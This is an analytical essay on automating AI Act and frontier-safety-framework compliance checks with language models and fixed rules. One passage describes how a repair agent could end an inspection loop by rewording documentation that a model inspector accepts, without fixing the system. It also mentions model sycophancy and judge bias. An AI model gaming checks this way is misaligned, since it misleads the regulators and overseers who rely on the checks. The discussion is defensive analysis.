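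Even a settled interpretation may not last. A programmer would probably have classed the following two traffic laws as easy to test, yet both led to disputes. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues describe a Swiss case in which a court decided that a driver who unbuckled a seat belt at a red light had done so "while driving". In Texas, a pregnant woman challenged a fine for using a lane reserved for cars with at least two occupants. She argued that her unborn child now counted as a passenger because the US Supreme Court had recently overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected the right to abortion.

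## Can language models check what fixed rules cannot?

A fixed rule can confirm that a provider has written down why a remaining risk is acceptable, but it can't assess the reason. A language model can at least read the reason and comment on it. For example, if the stated reason is that a recruiter reads every application, a model could search the company's other documents for signs that recruiters don't have the time.

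A language model can translate the law into rules, which people review and an ordinary program then runs. Reviewers have a chance to catch the model's mistakes before anyone relies on the rules, and the finished check gives the same answer every time. A model can also do the check itself, by reading a company's documents and judging whether the company complies.

### Translating the law into rules

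Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, built a pipeline in which language models turn policy documents into short structured rules. Each rule specifies who must do what, under which conditions and exceptions. The models also label a rule "testable" if they think it has an objective pass-or-fail test. The researchers tried the pipeline on four documents and compared the results with passages that people had marked as containing rules:

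| Document | Rules produced | Labelled testable | Marked passages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 8 to 15 | 51 | 33% | 55% |
| NIST's AI risk framework | 117 | 44% | 71% |
| Microsoft's responsible AI standard | 140 | 75% | 75% |
| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | 77 | 86% | 76% |

The AI Act came last on both measures. The pipeline covered only 11 of the Act's 20 marked passages, although with so few passages the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The run cost about $3.50 and took roughly an hour, while experienced people would have needed four to seven hours to write the same number of rules. The pipeline therefore saves less than a working day, and somebody still has to find the passages it missed.

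Some rules also lost part of their meaning because the models dropped qualifiers, mishandled exceptions within exceptions, and confused "may", "should" and "shall". In the rule on keeping logs, losing the phrase "under their control" would make an employer responsible for logs it never sees. The pipeline also merges rules that look alike. It combined two duties from the old Article 10(5), one to verify that other data wouldn't be enough to detect bias and one to record why sensitive data was necessary. Datla and colleagues treat these as one obligation, but a company could write the explanation without checking the alternatives.

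They tested small models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini. Larger models would probably miss less, but they still disagree about what the law means. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no questions. A program then searched for combinations of answers that led two trees to different outcomes. Of the 304 pairs of trees with enough in common to compare, roughly half gave different outcomes in at least one case.

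One of these cases concerned Article 5 of the AI Act and a system, sold to police forces, that infers people's race from their faces. Four models' trees prohibited the system and four allowed it. They differed on whether an exception for law enforcement applies by itself or only if the police acquired the data lawfully. The Commission and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch also read the exception differently, so the law is ambiguous on this point. A lawyer can decide such a case quickly once somebody describes it, but would struggle to spot it by comparing the trees. However, the method can't find mistakes that all the models share, and the models were given only the provision, without recitals or guidelines.

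A language model's errors are easier to find when the correct answers are already known. The Dutch government uses official decision models to tell people whether they need an environmental permit. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, asked GPT-5.1, with its reasoning switched off, to write versions of these models from the legal text. Even when GPT-5.1 was given the official list of questions and outcomes, its versions gave the official answer in only 51% to 53% of test cases on average. One version of a rule about wind turbine noise was very similar in structure to the official one but agreed with it in only 30% of cases, so comparing structure alone would have misled a reviewer.

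*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and Wei, 2026) reports much better results with tax forms. The best model alone was 66% accurate. When the researchers checked its work cell by cell against human-written tax returns and had the errors repaired, accuracy rose to 100% on 51 new returns. But every box on a tax return has a correct figure, and there is no comparable set of correct answers for "acceptable" risk.

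Without an answer key, a wrong rule can go unnoticed because it still runs. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four translations by a model from January 2024. Three contained errors that the researchers noticed only while preparing the paper. The model also left out time limits unless asked to include them. In an AI Act rule, that omission could mean applying the high-risk duties before they start.

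Asking another model to review the rules may not be enough. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes tests in which ordinary programs found every structural fault that researchers had planted in sets of rules. When one of 64 rules could never apply, models reviewing code and prompts found it in only two or three cases out of ten.

### What a proof can add

Models can also write mathematical proofs that software does what its specification requires. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this is an excellent use for them. A small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects the invalid ones, so it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense.

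A model might, for example, prove that a company's software never deletes a log less than 180 days old. Even if the proof is correct, the company could still break the law, because six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days. Somebody has to define the right property before a model can prove it, and defining it is most of the work when the law requires "appropriate" accuracy.

### Reading documents instead of asking a person

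For checks that a scanner can't do, SCAP includes a questionnaire language, OCIL, which is used to put questions to a person and record the answers. A language model could answer many of the same questions from the provider's documents and quote the sentences it relied on. But the model would depend on the provider's description of its own system, while a person may know things that no document mentions, such as that nobody has opened the logs since March.

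In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested how closely models' judgements match those of legal experts. Very little real technical documentation is public, so they had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems, including tools for hiring, exam proctoring and credit scoring. Each excerpt dealt with one of Articles 9, 10, 12, 14 and 15. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards subtle violations. Three people from a team of six law students, law graduates and lawyers then scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). Ten models scored the same excerpts on the same scale.

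The experts' agreement with each other was 0.651, where 1 is complete agreement. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.863 for agreement with the experts' median and was within one point of it on 113 of the 120 excerpts.

The two figures do not show that the model was more reliable than the experts, because the statistics differ and a median hides disagreement. For one credit-scoring excerpt, the experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5. A model that answered 5 would count as exactly right, even though one expert thought the system very unlikely to comply.

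These scores are out of date, because newer models have replaced all ten and the law has changed. But the test's design has a limitation that would still apply to newer models. The researchers told GPT-4.1 mini not to base violations on lies or missing details in the documentation, so the test measures whether a model can recognise a problem that the provider has honestly described, whereas a real provider might leave out a bias test that its system failed.

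*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tests newer models on an easier task, answering questions about the Act. Its 110 questions are based on the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the amendment took effect. GPT-5.5, given web search or excerpts of the Act, answered about 89% of them fully correctly. Only two of the five specialist assistants in the test consistently beat it.

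Some answers marked wrong may have been right. One question asked whether a system that only structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. The marking scheme required a clear "no", and 45 of 48 judgements were fails, including judgements of answers that said "not necessarily". But the exemption for such tasks never covers profiling, so "not necessarily" seems the better answer. Virgolin and colleagues accept that this marking may partly reflect the question writer's preference.

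### An Inspector and a Mechanic

Marino and Lane go further and propose that software also repair the problems it finds. Their "Inspector" examines an AI system and, if it finds a breach, sends a diagnosis to a "Mechanic". The diagnosis must be specific, for instance naming the faulty dataset and the part of Article 10 it breaches. The Mechanic then corrects the data or retrains the model, and the cycle repeats until the Inspector finds no breach. The proposal is a blueprint, and the Inspector could be a language model, a set of fixed rules or a collection of tests.

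They consider a false pass worse than a false fail. If the Inspector passes a system that breaks the law, the Mechanic does nothing, and the provider may face a fine or the system may harm somebody. A false fail usually leads to an unnecessary repair, although the repair could itself create a breach.

By that standard, some models in *AIReg-Bench* were much riskier to rely on than others. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts' median and only 2% lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10% of them higher and 30% lower, so its mistakes were mostly on the safer side. Asking GPT-4o for harsh scores made it less lenient, but its scores then matched the experts' less well overall.

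The repair loop also creates a risk, because Marino and Lane would let the Mechanic edit documentation as well as code and data. If the Inspector is a language model that reads the documentation, the Mechanic could end the loop by finding wording that the Inspector accepts, without improving the system. A final check by a different inspector, whose results the Mechanic never receives, would make this less likely.

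### Repeated runs, stated reasons and conflicts of interest

A language model can give different verdicts on the same documents. When Virgolin and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to mark each answer three times, the overall scores varied by less than 1%. But they had given it short, specific marking criteria, and a question about acceptable risk leaves much more room for variation.

Even modest variation matters if a provider can keep trying. Suppose a model would pass a doubtful system one time in five. The chance of at least one pass in ten runs is:

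1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The compliance record should therefore include every run, and a person should decide when the verdicts differ.

Models may also change an answer to agree with the user, even when the new answer is wrong, according to earlier research cited by Virgolin and colleagues. In a harder version of their own test, a simulated user suggested that each answer might contain errors. GPT-5.5's share of fully correct answers fell from 89% to 85% with web search, but hardly changed with excerpts of the Act.

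Another objection is that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its verdict. Marino and colleagues asked the models for explanations but measured only their scores. When the researchers withheld the text of the relevant article, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts fell from 0.775 to 0.654. It still matched them fairly well without the wording it was supposed to apply, perhaps because it remembered the Act from training.

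An auditor can test a language model's stated reason for a verdict by changing the fact it mentions. If the stated reason for failing a chatbot is that staff review only 50 answers a day, the auditor can change the number to 500 and run the model again. If the verdict and score stay the same, the number probably mattered less than the explanation suggested. Fixed rules don't need this test because anyone can read the comparison they make.

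The conflict of interest is hardest to dismiss when a developer uses its own model to judge its compliance. The model's training could hide a bias towards leniency, whereas a provider that chooses its own pass mark at least has to write it down. Virgolin and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models acting as judges favoured their own output. And any provider could learn which phrases a particular model rates highly and put them in its documentation.

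Using another company's model removes the most direct conflict, but the two models may make the same mistakes. In *AIReg-Bench*, the agreement between OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok 3 mini was 0.92, but their agreement with the experts was only 0.775 and 0.730. Each model scored 42.5% of the excerpts higher than the experts did. A company that used both could easily take their agreement as independent confirmation when both were too lenient.

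An auditor or regulator could run the Inspector instead. Marino and Lane see this as a useful outside check, but note that the developer might then withhold some information. The Inspector's diagnosis could be too vague for the Mechanic to use.

### Laws that wait for cheap compliance

If models become good enough at this work, regulation could cost companies much less. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future AI systems to run safety tests, file reports, track changes in the law and write to regulators. The two generally take opposite sides on how strictly to regulate AI, but agree that cheap compliance would make that choice easier.

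They propose "automatability triggers", under which a law takes effect only once software can do most of the compliance work. Their example is a law restricting the export of models that would greatly help a novice engineer a pathogen. It would start a month after the US commerce secretary found that an automated tool could identify these models. The tool would have to:

- wrongly flag no more than 1% of the models outside the law
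- miss no more than 1% of the models the law covers
- cost no more than $10,000 per model
- be available to every affected company on fair terms
- produce a summary that people can easily check

The numbers are illustrative. The EU's 2026 amendment dealt with a similar problem by setting later dates, which are easier for companies to plan around, but the tools may not be ready by then.

O'Keefe and Frazier concede that some compliance work will stay expensive. Software agents can't physically guard a data centre, shorten a compulsory six-month wait, or replace people in tests that need human participants, such as a trial of whether recruiters notice a hiring tool's mistakes. They also accept that companies might mislead compliance tools and that officials would struggle to measure the savings. The most serious danger is that a trigger could come too late, if AI systems become dangerous before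 they become good at compliance.

The 1% limits would also be very hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, officials would have to test it on about 300 such models without a miss. That many may never exist unless somebody builds them for the test, which would mean creating hundreds of the models the law is supposed to control. The secretary could accept weaker evidence, but the error rate would then be partly a guess.

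## Can a frontier safety framework be written as checks?

A frontier safety framework looks easier to turn into rules than most of the AI Act, because many of its commitments already have an if-then form. To check such a commitment, a program needs five things:

- a trigger, the event that starts an assessment
- an evaluation, the way the developer measures the model or its effects
- a threshold, the result that counts as crossing the line
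- a consequence, what the developer must then do
- a disclosure, what the developer must tell the public or a regulator

A program can usually check the trigger if it is a date, but the threshold tends to be much harder to check, even when it contains a number.

### One commitment in five parts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a commitment about AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, gives a rationale: faster research could make all the policy's other threats develop very quickly. The commitment might look like this as a rule:

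```
id:           ANT-automated-research
source:       Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, section 1
who:          Anthropic
trigger:      A Risk Report is due
evaluation:   Compare the rate of AI progress with a baseline
threshold:    Either (1) models could replace all research
              scientists and engineers at competitive cost
              or (2) progress is twice the baseline, observed
              or expected, and automation is a plausible cause
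consequence:  Security research, logging of AI development,
              alignment assessments, tests of safeguards
disclosure:   Risk Report with an external review
```

A Risk Report is Anthropic's regular account of how dangerous its models are. A program could decide something about every part of the rule, but rarely the main point:

| Part | A program could decide | A person must decide |
|---|---|---|
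| Trigger | Whether the report is late | Which date counts |
| Evaluation | Whether somebody calculated a rate | Whether the measure captures AI progress as a whole |
| Threshold | Whether the calculated ratio is at least 2 | The baseline, the expectation and the cause |
| Consequence | Whether logging is on | Whether the logs cover all critical work |
| Disclosure | Whether the report and review exist | Whether the reviewer is "candid and disinterested" |

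The existence of a document proves little about whether its conclusions are supported. In May, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. One problem was a staff survey that had a small sample and insufficiently detailed questions, but would still have passed a check that only looked for a survey.

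Even the number in the threshold is easy to encode wrongly. In the policy's example, a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, so models gain by a factor of 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

A programmer who doubled the 9 would test for a factor of 18, which is only about 1.3 times the normal rate (log 18 / log 9 ≈ 1.3).

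The wording around the number was also ambiguous. Version 3.0 described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". After readers pointed this out, Anthropic explained that the phrase could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 clarified the definition, and the current version explicitly refers to progress.

The difference between productivity and progress is large. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of normal improvement in one year. Researchers would have to work more than three times as fast to achieve this, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates very roughly that doubling overall progress now requires researchers to work ten times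 as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. A rule based on productivity would therefore have easily returned "met", while the rule based on progress was still borderline.

The consequence is also weaker than it looks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that at this threshold the company commits to pursue goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of plans that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. One goal was to develop an in-house method for finding jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them through its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026, before its target date of 1 January 2027. A program can compare those dates, but the test of success was a report on whether the in-house findings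 were "more substantial in aggregate", which is a judgement.

### Deadlines, documents and named officers

The duties around a framework are much easier to check than the commitments inside it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes several of these duties in California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and quotes others from the frameworks. The table also includes the reporting interval that GovAI gives for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

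| Duty | Where it comes from | What a program can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days | SB 53 | The dates of the change and the publication |
| Assess the framework at least every 12 months | EU Code | The dates of successive assessments |
| Give each update to the AI Office within five business days | EU Code | The dates of the update and its delivery |
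| Include a changelog with each update | EU Code | Whether the changelog exists |
| Publish a Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Anthropic, version 3.0 | The dates of successive reports |
| Discuss improvements to the framework at least every 12 months | Microsoft, February 2026 | The dates of the discussions |

Some of these checks still depend on a person's decision. SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification", so somebody has to decide whether a change starts the 30-day period. If a developer considers a change immaterial, it would record no deadline, and the check would return "notapplicable".

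A rule that checks Anthropic's interval of "every 3 to 6 months" has to specify whether a report may come early. Read literally, the interval would fail a company that published its next report after two months, although nobody is likely to object to that. The rule also has to specify whether the interval runs between publication dates or between the dates for which the reports assess the models. These dates can differ, as in Anthropic's August report, which covers models as they stood on 15 July.

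A program could also look for the name of the executive responsible for risk, but few frameworks provide one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve developers on having a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median score was 0%. Anthropic got 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% each for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail.

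### "Significantly help" and "sufficient mitigations"

A framework's commitments usually depend on words that nobody has turned into a measurement. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. A trial could give volunteers a harmless substitute task and let half of them use the model. Suppose 2% succeed without it and 4% with it. The model has doubled the success rate but raised it by only two percentage points. Someone has to decide whether that is significant help, and whether the substitute task was similar enough to making a weapon.

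Judging the safeguards can be just as hard. Version 1.1 of Meta's framework, which Zhu quotes, said the company would not release a model externally if evaluations put it at "high" risk. Once people had rated the model, a program could easily check this:

```
if risk_rating is "high" and released is "yes":   return fail
```

Version 2 lets Meta release such a model if "sufficient mitigations" reduce its risk to a moderate level or lower. This may well be a better policy, since a dangerous model with excellent safeguards could be safer than a weaker model with none. But a program can no longer check whether Meta complied from the rating and release date alone, because someone must also judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

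Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be needed. Its recommendations for the industry therefore ask developers for a "strong argument" that risks are low. The policy concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

### A threshold met by expectation

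In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The announcement came in an amended S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the filings with Anthropic's other documents:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk Report | Leading indicators suggest a speed-up of "less than a factor of 2" |
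| 2 November | First amended filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended filing | Anthropic has met it |

The last two documents can both be right, despite appearing to contradict each other, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's overall rate of progress. A rule would need a field specifying whether its target is a model or the company. Otherwise, the same company could get "not met" one day and "met" the next without anything having changed.

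According to the filing, the company based the decision on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on anything current models had shown. The policy allows this because the threshold covers a doubling that the company can "observe or expect".

METR published its own findings on 5 November, after examining non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said the models might already have crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated an implied speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. A program with a threshold of 2 would return "not met" for that figure, or "met" if it first rounded to one decimal place. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not met" for July.

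METR's broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated the rate of more recent progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the estimate as roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. A check that used the central estimate would return "met", but one that required the whole range to be above 2 would not. For an early warning, using the central estimate is probably safer, because a missed warning could do more harm than a false one.

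The answer also depends on the baseline, which Anthropic's policy defines as the fastest extended progress before AI contributed significantly to research. Suppose a capability index rose by 10 points in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 24 in 2026. The speed-up in 2026 is 2.4 if the baseline is 2024, but about 1.7 if it is 2025. Choosing between them means deciding how much AI had already helped research in 2025. Anthropic's August report gives a cautious answer, attributing that year's speed-up mainly to other factors but describing AI as a key reason the faster trend continued.

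These are problems with measuring the past, and better data could reduce them. Checking an expectation is different. A scanner reads a machine's current settings, and anyone who doubts the result can read them again, but a model that doesn't exist yet has no settings to read. A program could compare the company's forecast with 2, but it couldn't check the forecast itself.

Outsiders can't easily check that number either. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected speed-up. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Zinner reports that the redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to protect information that could accelerate other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers with the company's conclusion and little of its reasoning.

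Removing "or expect" would make the rule easier to check but less useful, because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. If a check needed a full year of data at double speed, the company would have made two years' worth of progress before the check returned "met".

A program could instead check how accurate the company's forecasts are. The company would record each forecast with a date, a probability and the measure it will use, and the program would later compare the forecast with the result. For example, Anthropic might give an 80% chance that progress will reach twice the baseline by June 2027. One wrong forecast wouldn't show much, since even well-judged 80% forecasts are wrong one time in five. Twenty forecasts would give a better idea of whether to trust the company's expectations.

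The decision could enter the system as a signed declaration, as a lawyer's decision does under the AI Act. The program would then check the consequences. But Anthropic's policy lists its planned measures without deadlines, so a rule can't determine whether they are late, and the company was still "evaluating the implications" when it filed.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She based this on the speed-up METR had reported, whereas Anthropic based its decision four days later on expectations. If both are right, the rule returns "met" for two different reasons, and its record should show which one the company used.

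### What cost the frameworks marks

Anthropic's policy is more detailed than most. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

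A developer that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would have scored 54%. This suggests that the low scores don't simply reflect impossible standards:

| Area | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The largest gap is in governance, which includes some of the easiest things to check, such as whether the company has a risk officer or an internal audit. Seven of the twelve got no credit for involving internal auditors. Developers can't attribute that to immature science, as they reasonably might with a weak test of biological risk.

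Most developers scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Their plans for preventing loss of control mostly described research they hoped to do. Many also used noncommittal phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", even for decisions as important as pausing development.

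Stelling and colleagues want frameworks to pair a measurement of the risk with a measurement of the safeguard. For example, a developer could commit to filters that block at least 99.9% of requests for help with a dangerous task if more than 5% of novices complete the task with the model's help. The numbers are illustrative, and both measurements are proxies. But a program could run the check, and a critic could argue that 99.9% was too low.

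The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. They also involve judgement, as Stelling and colleagues accept. They are becoming outdated too, since at least six of the twelve developers have revised their frameworks in 2026.

### Changes that developers don't point out

A revision to a framework can make an existing check wrong, so anyone maintaining the rules needs to know exactly what changed. Zhu studied how well developers explain their changes. He collected every public framework version he could find from the twelve developers and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven of them, tracing 710 commitments.

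A change counted as material if it altered at least one of six things: scope, threshold or trigger, who acts, the strength of the obligation, what the developer discloses, or the consequence. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, for instance, but renumbering a section isn't. Zhu then asked whether somebody who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about each change. He calculated two rates:

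strict rate = (unmentioned + partly mentioned) / all material changes

lenient rate = unmentioned / all material changes

A change was partly mentioned if the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. xAI published no accounts, which left eight pairs with 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of these and partly mentioned 134. The omission rate was 64% if partly mentioned changes count as omissions (the strict rate) and 30% if they don't (the lenient rate).

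Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to about 48%. New commitments don't always make a framework stricter, but the 75% figure alone would give too bleak a picture.

On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were also hard to spot, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the rates were almost the same, at 33% and 30%. So developers left out weakenings only slightly more often than strengthenings, but described them more vaguely. Zhu draws no conclusion about the developers' motives.

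A Claude model first coded the changes under written instructions, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked 45 of the others. The same model coded everything three more times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows on which any run disagreed. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. Zhu was the only human coder, and he had designed both the measure and the instructions.

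The two other models agreed closely with Zhu's final codes on which changes were material, scoring 0.94 and 1.00, where 1 is complete agreement. They scored only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced a change, partly announced it or left it out. Both scores are below 0.667, a common minimum for even tentative conclusions.

That disagreement affects the two rates very differently. After the re-examination, the strict rate fell from 67% to 64%, and the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The strict rate looks fairly reliable, while the lenient one depends a lot on what counts as a partial mention.

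Using Claude also creates a possible conflict of interest, because Anthropic makes it and Anthropic's framework accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. The results don't obviously favour the company, and leaving out its framework lowers the share of weakenings to 67%. Coding by people or by another company's model would still be more convincing. Zhu has released the data, so others can recode the changes.

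### A record for each changed rule

A long explanation of a new version can still leave out many of the changes. Anthropic's account of the move from version 2.2 to 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, but 58 of the 86 material changes were unmentioned or only partly mentioned. Anthropic explains the thinking behind the changes in its announcement of version 3.0 (2026), which is useful, but somebody updating a rule file needs a list of them.

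A redline, a copy with every edit marked, works better. Anthropic publishes redlines for most of its revisions, though not for that one. For version 3.1, the company described the changes as two minor updates that did not significantly alter the substance, but Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline marked all five, while the written accounts omitted or only partly described two. But a redline doesn't show which edits matter, and it doesn't always make clear whether an edit strengthens or weakens a commitment.

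Version numbers aren't reliable on their own either. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file at the same address or under the same version label without giving it a new identifier. Two of the replacements were material. A rule file should therefore store a digital fingerprint of the framework, so that a program can detect a change in the text even if the label stays the same.

The record for one changed rule might look like this, using an edit to Google DeepMind's framework:

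```
rule:         GDM-research-speed-up
versions:     2.0 to 3.0
old text:     "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from
              2020-2024 rates"
new text:     "substantially accelerating from historical rates"
changed:      Threshold
direction:    Weaker
announced:    Partly (thresholds "sharpened")
old check:    Ratio to 2020-2024 rate is at least 2
new check:    Manual
```

The developer announced that it had sharpened its definitions, but this definition lost both its example figure and its baseline period. Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change and its direction, which he says neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires. A justification can explain why a framework changed without identifying each commitment that changed, and a changelog can describe changes in groups.

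Without such records, a compliance score can rise because a commitment became vaguer. xAI's framework used to require a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test suite for model honesty. The June 2026 version replaced that limit with general criteria for acceptable risk. A model with a 60% dishonesty rate would have failed the old check. Under the new version, the rule has no automatic check, so it returns "notchecked". SCAP's scoring would leave it out, which would raise the score even though the model was just as dishonest.

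### Should frameworks be precise this early?

The same example supports the main argument against precision. A model could lie in 49% of the test's cases and still meet xAI's limit. As with a fixed accuracy figure in a law, a company may aim for that number and stop there. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

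On the other side, Stelling and colleagues argue that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its word. An explicit limit also lets outsiders see when a company later weakens it. Anyone could see that xAI's 50% limit was generous, but it is much harder to show that "acceptable" risk is too generous, because the company can always say it meant something stricter.

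Entrenchment seems a greater danger for laws than for frameworks. A parliament may need years to correct a bad number, but developers change their frameworks often, and so far they have dropped precise commitments more easily than they have become stuck with them. Several have dropped numbers altogether. Naver used to aim to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold, but has since replaced that commitment.

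Some dangers have no good measurement, such as how much a model would help someone make a weapon. For these, a precise threshold could be worse than an honest judgement. Developers could now set precise deadlines, name responsible officers and specify their disclosure duties, because none of these depends on measuring a danger.

For thresholds in between, a developer could publish a provisional number with the reason for it and a review date. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy came close to this. It called for a new assessment once six months of improvements to a model had accumulated, and a program could check the date. The measure was crude, but the policy explained that it used calendar time because the company had no metric for the effect of the improvements.

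The remaining danger is that a developer will relax a threshold just as its models approach it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated research among the policy's changes, only three months before the company decided it had met the threshold. The update may only have clarified the wording. Running the old and new checks side by side for a year after any such change would show whether the new wording had changed the result.

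## What does a passing result prove, and who would accept it?

A company whose AI system passes every check has evidence about what the checks measured, but the AI Act gives that evidence no legal status of its own. The Act instead requires a conformity assessment and specifies who must carry it out and which documents can make it easier.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

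The most useful of these documents is a harmonised standard. If a high-risk system follows one, and the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the requirements. Article 40 of the Act limits this presumption to "the extent that those standards cover those requirements", so a system that follows a standard on accuracy alone is not presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements. An authority can still show that the system breaks the law, but it has to produce the evidence.

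The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, how it cites a standard. It requests the standard, reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, adopts a decision to publish the reference. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, several EU officials attend the drafting committee's meetings but don't write the standards.

The standards are late. The Commission requested them from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament research service's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026). They adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. EN 18286 is the final version of prEN 18286, the draft in which Cilla Ugarte and colleagues hoped to see executable rules.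 The other standards were still in development in late October.

EN 18286 covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Its legal effect is less clear than the citation suggests. The quality management duty is in Article 17, which is in Section 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but for those systems Article 40(1) mentions only Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15). A sentence that the European Union added to Article 40(2) in 2026 refers to a presumption for both sections, so lawmakers probably expect the standard to count towards Article 17. Either way, a company could follow EN 18286 exactly and still sell an inaccurate hiring tool.

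Later standards may set pass marks for whole industries, so it matters who proposes those marks and why. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about the development of EU standards for AI (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission could also fill the gaps itself by adopting common specifications, but *Article 41* sets two conditions. First, the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline or delivered inadequate standards. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a standard covering the requirements, with none expected "within a reasonable period". The missed deadlines probably satisfy the first condition, but the second depends on how long the Commission is prepared to wait.

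A common specification gives the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but a provider that doesn't comply with it must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal the specification once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, so any check based on the specification would need updating.

Evidence of compliance with another EU law can sometimes count too. The 2026 amendment repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. Under this rule, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential cybersecurity requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them.

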